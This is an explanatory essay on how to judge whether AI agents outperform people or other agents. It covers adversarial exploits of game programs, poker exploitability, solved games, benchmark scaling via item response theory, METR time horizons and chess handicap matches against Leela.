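In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues have since tried a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 games from the original attack, it cut the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. That is a real improvement in recognizing rings, but the test used old games, and no attacker had trained against the new network. KataGo's first defense also looked good on that kind of test.

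KataGo itself switched to transformers in August 2026. According to KataGo's training site, the new networks are stronger than all earlier ones, but their ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the new networks, but the failure of the 2024 transformer is a reason not to assume they are safe.

### Dota, StarCraft and poker

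In 2017, an OpenAI program for one-on-one games of the video game Dota 2 beat several top professionals. Within days, visitors to an event where it played had beaten it dozens of times. Some won by leading its foot soldiers on a chase around the map while their own foot soldiers destroyed its tower.

Its successor, OpenAI Five, played the full five-a-side game with a limited choice of characters. It beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then let anyone play it for four days, and it won 7,215 games and lost 42. That record corresponds to a lead of about 890 Elo points over the average challenger.

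But only 29 of the 3,193 teams ever beat the program, so 13 of its 42 losses were to teams that had already beaten it once. If it had the same 0.6% chance of losing every game, those 29 teams would have needed about 2,200 more games to win 13 more times, but the average team played just over two games. Some of the 29 may have found a weakness, and others may have been very good. Either way, the program's overall win rate of 99.4% is a poor guide to its chances against those teams.

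DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, beat the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz by 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind used a different version of the program in each game, so neither player had a chance to learn one version's habits. In January 2019 Komincz played one more game, against a new version with a more restricted view of the map, and won. He repeatedly flew a few units to the back of its base, and each time the program turned its whole army around to deal with them.

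DeepMind then made the search for weaknesses part of the training. The league that produced the final AlphaStar had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine *exploiters*, which trained to find flaws in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The final version was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It played them under anonymous accounts, so the rating measures its play against people who hadn't prepared for it.

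Poker programs provide the best measurements because researchers can calculate a best response exactly in some versions of the game and approximate it in others. The usual unit is the big blind, the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. In two-player games, a player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand on average, and professionals consider a profit of 0.05 per hand substantial.

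In 2008 the program Polaris beat a team of professionals at two-player limit hold'em, in which the size of each bet is fixed. Three years later, researchers at the University of Alberta calculated that a perfect opponent could have won about a quarter of a big blind per hand from it. The results were worse for no-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling, in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017), found that a simple search for good replies could win more than three big blinds per hand from several leading programs, which would have lost less to it by folding every hand. The programs' competition results against each other had not revealed this weakness.

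The same search lost money against DeepStack, a newer program that recalculates its strategy as each hand unfolds. That is encouraging, but DeepStack may still have weaknesses that this method didn't find.

### When a proof replaces the record

In some games, such as checkers, we don't need a head-to-head record because someone has proved that a strategy is safe against every opponent. Marion Tinsley, probably the best human checkers player ever, beat the program Chinook in 1992 with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. In a 1994 rematch, Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, and he died the following year.

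In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, and his colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They worked backward from the end of the game to build a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and searched forward from the start until the lines of play reached the database. The proof had to cover every move the opponent could make but needed only one good reply to each, so it could skip most of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions in checkers.

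With this proof, Chinook can never lose a game to Tinsley or anyone else. No number of games could establish that. But the proof doesn't show that Chinook would dominate Tinsley. They drew 39 of their 45 games, and a perfect Chinook might have drawn all of them. To prove dominance, we need a position from which one side can force a win, like the king-and-rook endings that El Ajedrecista played.

Bowling and colleagues did something similar for two-player limit hold'em in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015). Every poker player loses some hands, so the guarantee concerns average winnings when the players take turns as dealer. Their program, Cepheus, reached an exploitability of just under 0.001 big blinds per hand, about 1/250 of Polaris's.

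They called the game "essentially" solved because nobody could live long enough to notice the difference from perfect play. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands, so the standard error of their average result would be 5 / √61,000,000, or 0.00064 big blinds. To be convincing at the 95% level, their average profit would have to be about 1.64 standard errors above zero, or 0.00105 big blinds per hand, and even a perfect opponent would win less than that.

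Strong play alone doesn't guarantee success against every opponent. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats people and strong programs, from perfect play, which chooses a best move in every position. Researchers can test this distinction in solved games such as Connect Four, where a program may win nearly all its games and still make moves that a perfect opponent would punish. In full-size Go, solvers have so far managed only local problems. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines 83 of these, each about whether a group of stones can survive.

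All these proofs require fixed rules, a complete list of possible moves, and an exact value for each outcome. The poker guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who can see the program's cards, because the proof doesn't include looking at them as a move. It also fails if a third player joins, because two players can hurt the third even if that player uses an equilibrium strategy. The definition of winning matters just as much. The first adversary beat KataGo only because the scoring rules gave it points that human players would not have counted.

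### The opponent that does the opposite

There is also a theoretical limit on guarantees. In one simple game, a player called the evader writes down a 0 or a 1, and another, the predictor, guesses which. They repeat this indefinitely, and both remember all previous rounds. The predictor is *computable* if a computer program determines each of its guesses. An evader can run a copy of that program to see each guess in advance and write down the other digit, so a computable predictor can be wrong every time.

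Shane Legg used this construction in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The evader's program is the predictor's program plus a short instruction to reverse the answer, so every computable predictor loses to an opponent hardly more complex than itself. Legg also showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity must have roughly that level of complexity itself.

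In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), Bill Hibbard turned the problem into a contest between a predictor and an evader. He showed that the contest is an arms race over computing resources, because for any limit on computing time, some predictor with more time can learn to beat every evader within the limit, and the same holds with the roles reversed.

These results rule out a program that wins this game against every opponent, but they don't show that a given opponent could find the winning strategy or run it. The evader needs an exact copy of the predictor and enough computing power to finish each calculation before it moves. KataGo's attackers had something close to this because they could query its network at will. A weaker opponent without a copy might lose indefinitely.

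The results also don't apply to a predictor that tosses a fair coin, whose tosses no program can predict. It will be right half the time whatever the evader does, just as a random player breaks even at rock-paper-scissors. And in many games, knowing what the opponent will do isn't enough to win. Someone with a copy of Chinook could foresee its every reply and still not beat it, because it leaves no winning move to find.

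## Inferring strength from test scores instead of contests

Ratings can only compare agents linked by a chain of contests, and many pairs have no such link. AI models seldom compete against each other, but they take many tests, and people have taken some of the same ones. If test scores measured the abilities that win contests, we could use them to compare two agents with no opponent in common.

### A question as an opponent

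*Item response theory*, which grew up around human exams, treats a test question rather like an opponent. The test taker has an ability, θ, which nobody observes directly. The question has a difficulty, *b*, and in the common two-parameter version also a discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply it separates strong takers from weak ones:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

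The log-odds of a correct answer are therefore *a*(θ − *b*). On a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, someone with an ability of 1 has log-odds of 1.5 and answers correctly 82% of the time, while someone with an ability of −1 does so 18% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the figures would be 62% and 38%.

When every question's discrimination is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Each contest is between a test taker and a question, so any two takers are linked through the questions they share.

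Ability in this sense is different from accuracy, the share of correct answers. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that two AI models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on questions with different discriminations.

### Two agents that never took the same test

Suppose X scores 73% on an easy test and Y scores 50% on a hard one. We can't tell from those two scores alone which is better. But suppose a third agent, Z, scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, and both tests have a discrimination of 1. Z's log-odds are 1 above X's on the easy test and 1 below Y's on the hard one. So Y's ability is 2 above X's on the log-odds scale, and X should score about 12% on the hard test.

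If we don't know a test's discrimination, we need at least two linking agents of different known ability, because we have to estimate both the test's difficulty and its discrimination.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) on one scale. The team came from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings, after dropping any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Their formula is the two-parameter one, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

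score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The fit starts every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard routine then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme, much as FIDE's imaginary draws do for unbeaten players' ratings.

Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, just as adding the same amount to every Elo rating doesn't. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

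On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The difference in their scores depends on the test. The formula gives them 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, but 3% and 65% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

### How well one number predicts scores

The fitted capabilities reproduce the scores fairly well. They explain an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. This is a lenient test, because the capabilities were fitted to those same scores.

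A better check used outside data. Ho and colleagues took *time horizons*, a measure of how long a task a model can handle, and fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon. They fitted it on about 60% of the models that had a time horizon and used it to predict the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation. The median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%, so pooling many tests predicted time horizons better than a typical single benchmark did.

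Some of the failures follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The ranking of two models can evidently reverse from one kind of test to another. A single score can't represent that, just as an Elo rating can't represent a cycle.

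The choice of tests also affects the scale, just as the schedule affects Elo ratings. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) makes a related objection to item response theory, that adding new systems can change the estimated abilities of the old ones, which is awkward when new AI systems keep arriving. It instead describes what each task demands, such as how far away and how small a reward is, and infers one agent's abilities from its own successes and failures.

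### Human working time as difficulty

The best-known scale of this kind measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the statistics. METR's earlier suite had 228 software tasks. Several engineers, typically about four, attempted each one, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure. The original model for an AI's success on a task of length *t* is

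log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(*t*)

This is an item response curve that uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans as its difficulty. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

The success rate falls along this curve as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.56. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a task length of about 30 seconds, although a logistic curve is least reliable at its far end.

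In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If a 27-hour model had the same slope as GPT-5, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours and 99% on tasks of about six minutes.

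The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating time to difficulty and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting the people who tried and failed would raise them by 28% to 47%.

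Estimates of the same model's time horizon can also differ between sets of tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied a similar method to another set of tasks and got about 38 hours. This difference matters little for forecasting next year's models, because the doubling times are similar, but comparing a model with a person requires the time horizon itself.

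Even a precise level would not reflect speed because, as Nguyen and Fithian note, the method ignores how long the AI takes. A model that does a day's work in five minutes gets the same horizon as one that needs a week, but the faster model would have an enormous advantage in most contests.

### From solving a task to beating an opponent

All these models give the chance of success on a task. Predicting a contest also takes a rule for converting a difference in ability into a chance of winning, and the test scores don't provide one.

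An ability gap can easily be converted into odds of winning for a very simple contest, in which both agents get the same question and an agent wins if it alone answers correctly. If their errors are independent, the odds that the stronger agent wins rather than the weaker one are e^(slope × ability gap). The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4 is 1.05. If we treat each benchmark as a single question, GPT-5's odds are about 3 to 1 on WinoGrande and 67 to 1 on an imaginary benchmark with a slope of 4.

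So this contest fits the Bradley-Terry model, but the size of the favorite's lead depends on the slope. Nobody knows what slope to use for a negotiation or a war. It could be close to zero if the outcome depends mostly on luck, resources, or skills that the tests don't cover. Test takers also don't face an opponent who responds to their moves.

Chess has a well-tested rule of this sort. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, estimated players' strength from the quality of their moves and left the results of their games aside. A strong engine evaluates the available moves in each position. The model then assumes that a player chooses a move less often the worse it is:

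chance of a move = (chance of the best move)^(e^((*d*/*s*)^*c*))

Here *d* is how much worse the move is than the best one, in pawns and scaled to the position. Sensitivity, *s*, measures how small a difference the player notices, and is lower for better players. Consistency, *c*, controls how reliably the player avoids very bad moves. Suppose *s* is 0.1, *c* is 0.5, and the player finds the best move half the time. The player then chooses a move that is 0.1 pawns worse 15% of the time, and one 0.4 pawns worse about 0.6% of the time.

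Regan and Haworth fitted *s* and *c* to tournament games between players in narrow rating bands. The fits showed how move quality corresponds to Elo rating, and the relationship stayed nearly constant over the decades they studied. We can therefore grade the moves of two players who never met, estimate their ratings from those grades, and put the difference into the Elo formula. Regan later fitted a straight line relating average error to rating at the 2024 Olympiad. On that line, players with average errors of 0.08 and 0.05 are about 270 points apart, which gives the better player an expected score of 82%.

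This is possible because engines are much stronger than the players they grade, and because thousands of players have both graded moves and a record of results. But the rule describes people who are trying to play well. The adversary that beat KataGo would presumably have looked almost certain to lose if its moves had been graded in a similar way.

Regan and Haworth thought the method would transfer to other settings where each option has a well-defined value. Options in business, diplomacy and war rarely have one, because no one can measure how good a decision was. A cruder method is to collect results from contests between agents whose test scores we already have, such as AI models attacking and defending computer networks. We could use these to estimate the slope relating test scores to contest results, then test it on pairs we had held out, as with ratings.

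### Carrying scores over to new tests

Predicting a contest from a test is harder than predicting one test from another, and even test-to-test prediction works only moderately well. Zhang, Gong and colleagues tried the latter in *Beyond Scores* (April 2026), using 41 models and three mathematics benchmarks. They labeled each question with the abilities it needs, such as algebra or multi-step problem solving, and gave each model a separate score on each of 35 abilities. They estimated these scores from one benchmark and used them to predict which questions the model would get right on another.

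Their measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted score than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across benchmarks the averages were between 0.77 and 0.81. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 0.50 for a predictor that gives each model a single ability, but that result was inevitable because they gave every unseen question the same difficulty. The predictor therefore gave a model the same chance of success on every question and couldn't rank the questions. The study shows that knowing what a question requires is useful, but not that a single ability is useless for ranking models.

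Agreement between ability estimates from different benchmarks is more relevant to comparing agents. The median rank correlation was 0.66, which is respectable, but all three benchmarks use written mathematics questions.

Models do worse on less tidy work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which is built with the method of Ho and colleagues. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees. METR included some tasks that call for judgment in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

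### Scores that went out of date

A chess champion's strength changes slowly, so last year's rating is still informative. With AI models, a standing score can mislead within months.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that an agent has to figure out without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored below 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

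A score near zero gives only an upper limit on ability, just as a run of defeats gives only a lower limit on the winner's lead. It can't distinguish a model that is far from solving the test from one that is nearly there. The striking gap between people and AI on unfamiliar puzzles in March was therefore not enough to infer that people would keep winning. Ho and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own scale, where the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are because nearly every model is still on the flat part of the curve.

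The two figures for GPT-6.2 Astra also show that a score measures a model together with its setup. In a real contest, an opponent would face whichever setup the model's owners preferred.

Forecasts from the trend have done better than current scores, though they too have tended to be too low. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the best models up to September 2024, the line slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because models that reason at length before answering had arrived. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after Opus 4.6 came out, she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

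### Best performance and consistent performance

Most benchmarks report a model's average accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), by a team at Google, measures how reliably a model is right. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the team built them from questions that some model had gotten wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

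Random errors could cause a drop of that size. A model with a 3% chance of error on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time. But some errors were clearly concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

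Even occasional errors add up over a contest. An agent that makes the right decision 97% of the time gets through 40 decisions without an error only 30% of the time. In chess, a single blunder can lose the game however good the other 39 moves are.

Concentrated errors are worse because an opponent can look for them, as KataGo's attackers did. The agent's chance of success is then its score on its worst kind of question, however high its average.

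Some contests do reward an agent's best performance. Someone looking for a flaw in a program, or a proof of a theorem, can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. An agent that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20. So an agent might be formidable when attacking but unreliable when defending, and we can't use its average score to predict which side would win.

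### Tests that no person could pass

Claims that AI would dominate people concern abilities above the human range, beyond the upper limit of tests built around people. On METR's scale, a task has no human time until someone completes it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty by the share of the world's population that would succeed. If the scale uses powers of ten, a task that one person in 100 can do is at level 2, and a task that one in 1,000 can do is at level 3.

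This gives "above human level" a definite meaning, which it usually lacks because most published human baselines come from small or unrepresentative groups. Romero and colleagues extend results from such groups to the whole world by asking a language model to adjust the success rates for age, schooling and other factors, so the levels depend on how good those adjustments are. Because about eight billion people are alive, the scale stops just short of level 10, and a task that nobody can do has no level.

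*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) tries to set the difficulty of its problems without using anyone's performance. Each problem asks for the next terms of a sequence that the examiner built from a hidden rule, so the examiner knows the answer in advance. For example, "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" lists Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The test excludes sequences that also fit another rule that is about as simple. It would exclude "a, b, b, c, c" because the next letter could be *c* (the third letter appears three times) or *d* (every letter after the first appears twice).

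The difficulty of a problem, in bits, is

the cost of describing the rule, given the terms shown + log₂(the number of steps needed to run it)

The rule's size in bits comes from a small language model, and it is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the rule's wording. Each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the rule by systematic trial, so ten extra bits make the search about a thousand times as long.

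Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, and the models' abilities on the test correlated with Epoch's index at 0.76. The small model could also certify problems much too hard for GPT5Sol, the strongest model tested, over a range of about 190 bits.

This improves on tests that stop at the best human, because it could separate two agents that are both far above every person. But the computed difficulty is an upper bound, so a problem is easier than it appears if the search missed a shorter rule. The correlation between difficulty and success also comes from problems that some models solved. For harder problems, the claim that more bits mean greater difficulty rests on theory until a model can solve some of them. We also couldn't infer from a 100-bit lead at continuing sequences which agent would win a contest.

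### What the scores are supposed to measure

Jo and Wilson argue that every evaluation should state its theory of capability, meaning what the ability is and how it produces the observed scores. Most benchmarks report average accuracy, which amounts to assuming that a score is the true ability plus random error. Random errors cancel out over many questions. But AI models' answers also shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the settings, or the surrounding conversation, and adding more questions of the same kind won't remove these shifts.

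Jo and Wilson also describe theories in which a task involves several skills. In one version the test taker must have all of them, and in another any one is enough. Burden and colleagues used the first kind for virtual agents that had to see a reward and walk to it. They multiplied the chance of seeing the reward by the chance of walking to it successfully, because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from being good at walking.

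The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose a contest draws on ten skills. A succeeds 90% of the time at each of nine skills and 10% of the time at the tenth, while B succeeds 80% of the time at each of the ten.

| What the contest requires | A's chance of success | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One skill, picked at random | 82% | 80% |
| All ten skills | 4% | 11% |
| Whichever skill the opponent picks | 10% | 80% |

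A has the better average and would rank higher on a typical leaderboard, but B does far better if the opponent can choose where they compete. Regan and Haworth could check their rule for chess against many tournament games. For most of the contests people argue about, nobody has collected the results needed to tell which row applies.

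## Handicap matches as a measure of superiority

When one side wins every game, we learn very little from further games on level terms. Giving the stronger side a handicap makes the results informative again. In chess, the stronger player usually gives odds of a knight, rook or queen, which means starting without that piece. Handicaps were the earliest chess rating system. In the nineteenth century, a "rook player" was an amateur who needed an extra rook to compete with a master.

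### From an even match to a rating gap

To measure a gap this way, we look for the handicap at which A and B score equally, then work out how many rating points that handicap is worth. In Bradley-Terry terms,

log-odds that A beats B = *a* − *b* − *v*

where *v* is the value of the handicap. If results are even, the log-odds are zero and *v* equals the gap between the players. We can estimate *v* from other pairs who break even at the same handicap and whose rating gap we already know from level games.

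A 60–0 record on level terms gives only a lower bound on the rating gap between A and B. If A plays without a knight and wins about 30 of 60 games, we can estimate the gap at that handicap with a standard error of about 45 Elo points. To estimate the gap on level terms, we also need to know how many points a knight is worth, which depends on the players.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal quotes Larry Kaufman's estimates of how much stronger a player must be to give away a knight and still break even.

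| Player receiving the knight | Value of the knight in Elo points |
|---|---|
| International master, about 2400 | about 1,000 |
| Rated 1800 | 600 |
| Rated 1400 | 400 |
| Rated 1100 | 300 |
| Rated 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | about 50 |

Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that starting with an extra one rarely decides the game. In the TalkChess thread *Human odds games*, one player reports beating most people while playing without a queen or rooks, and beating some children while playing with only a knight, a bishop and pawns.

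The top row of the table, the one that matters for programs, is the least certain. A player 1,000 points above an international master would have a rating of 3400, and no human has reached 2900. The estimate must therefore rest on the ratings of programs or on a trend among weaker players. In *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, a tester had the engine Komodo 14 play itself 1,000 times with one side missing a knight. That side won one game and drew one, which makes the knight worth about 1,130 points. In games between unrelated engines, however, the knight was worth less than 1,000. *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, the thread that Blass began, quotes other estimates of 800 points for a knight and 1,250 for a rook.

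### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal, whose rating would be about 1100, tried to find out what handicap would make a game against Stockfish 14 winnable. Stockfish played at the highest level that Lichess offers, with a second of calculation per move.

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, titotal won about half. Against Stockfish without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw and needed some 30 more to get a win, a success rate of about 2%. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

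titotal won by avoiding risks and trading pieces at every chance. By the usual count (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), titotal started with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. Once all the knights and bishops were gone, it was 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it usually stays in its corner until late in the game. titotal therefore played the opening on almost equal terms, and had often lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook came into play.

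These results don't fit other people's rates for converting material into Elo points. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project whose programs give handicaps to people on Lichess, estimates that each point of material is worth about 70 Elo points. It counts two bishops as 2.4 points more than a rook. By these estimates, removing the bishops instead of the rook should have raised titotal's success rate from 2% to about 5%. At 5%, the two wins that titotal describes in the first four games without the bishops would happen about one time in 70.

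The samples are small, and nine wins in ten games is compatible with a true win rate from 56% to nearly 100%. A more serious problem is that Stockfish wasn't designed to play without a queen. It chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. If every move loses against best play, the least bad one may lead to a simple position that an amateur can win. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better in this situation by setting traps that an amateur would fall into.

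### Programs built to play without a piece

Leela's developers ran into the same problem. The play of ordinary versions of their program deteriorated quickly as the piece handicap grew. The neural network sometimes seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board.

They then trained networks specially for handicap games. Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network learns from between 100,000 and 500,000 games in which a Leela network that lacks a piece plays a network that imitates people. The two never swap roles, so the new network learns to predict strong play from one side and human play from the other.

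In February 2025 the team also changed how the programs search, using a method described in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025). An ordinary search explores possible continuations and gradually concentrates on the best moves it has found for each side. The new search does this for Leela's moves, but only briefly for the opponent's. After a set number of visits to a position, it fixes how often it tries each of the opponent's replies, including the mistakes. From then on, the search keeps improving Leela's moves but not the imagined opponent's.

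Joshi tested both searches without a queen against a fixed opponent. The table shows the percentage of wins.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | New search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more calculation made the ordinary search worse, because it found the correct answer to each of its own traps and stopped setting them. The new search kept improving with more calculation, and it raised the programs' results against people online by about 150 Elo points.

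*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes the resulting style. Leela avoids exchanges, even when that means retreating to a worse square, and steers for pawn structures that people have rarely seen. It plays this way to exploit human opponents, though an opponent as strong as Leela would punish some of these moves.

The gain is clearest when the handicap and the time limit are the same. Playing without one of its knights, the engine Komodo Dragon won three, drew eight and lost ten of 21 games against three grandmasters, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that a specially trained Leela network later played 18 games under the same conditions against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing two and losing two. If the opponents were equally strong, the difference is about 400 Elo points. The Leela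 match was unofficial and came before the improved search.

### The best players in fast games

The Leela programs have since played most of the world's best blitz players willing to try them.

| Missing piece | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | 13, 2, 1 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | 7, 5, 2 |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 39, 11, 9 |
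| Rook | Strong players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s a move | 18, 8, 5 |

Hikaru Nakamura played three handicap matches against Leela in 2025. He drew the first, in which Leela played without a queen and the games were even faster than blitz. He lost the second 14–2, with Leela playing without a knight. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that this was a good result, since other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games, with no wins. Kaufman thought that removing a rook would make a blitz match competitive. Leela played the third match without a rook, and Nakamura lost 9½–4½, although he had expected the larger handicap to help more than it did (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

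*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games. Leela played without a queen and the human without a knight. With three minutes each and no added time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won by 20 to 14.

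Xiong's score of 20 out of 34 is some evidence that queen for knight is about the right handicap for him, since someone with even chances in every game would score at least that well about one time in five. Xiong also had a losing record on his first day, and said that practice against Leela without a queen had helped.

A second challenge opened on March 21. Leela played without either knight, and players again had only three minutes. Kaufman expected it would take another player of about Xiong's strength to win.

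### How much time the human has

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected in the thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026) that blitz proves nothing, because people overlook simple things when they hurry. Kaufman answered that a strong grandmaster in blitz plays about as well as a 2200-rated player with half an hour. If so, we could infer from a blitz result how Leela would do in a slower game against a weaker opponent, and Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

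The event in Jerusalem on November 29, 2025 tested this. The human players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and cash prizes gave them a reason to try. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela played 31 games without a rook and won 18, drew eight and lost five. Against humans with an average rating of 2166, that score gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, about the level of a FIDE Master, a title two steps below grandmaster. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once.

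Against top-50 grandmasters in blitz, with the same handicap, Leela had performed at 2909, so the extra time for the humans seems to have lowered its performance by about 600 points. The comparison is rough because the players were different. Most of those in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. But extra time clearly helps the humans. Kaufman, who is 78, generally loses to Leela in blitz when it plays without its queen, but generally wins with more time.

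After the Jerusalem event, Kaufman estimated that in slow games Leela would break even with a 2400-rated player when playing without a rook, and with a 2600-rated player when playing without a knight. By the Elo formula, a champion rated 2780 would score about 90% against Leela without a rook and 74% against Leela without a knight. The handicap for an even match with the champion would therefore have to be smaller than a knight. Blass, who organized the event, guessed that it would be between two pawns and a knight.

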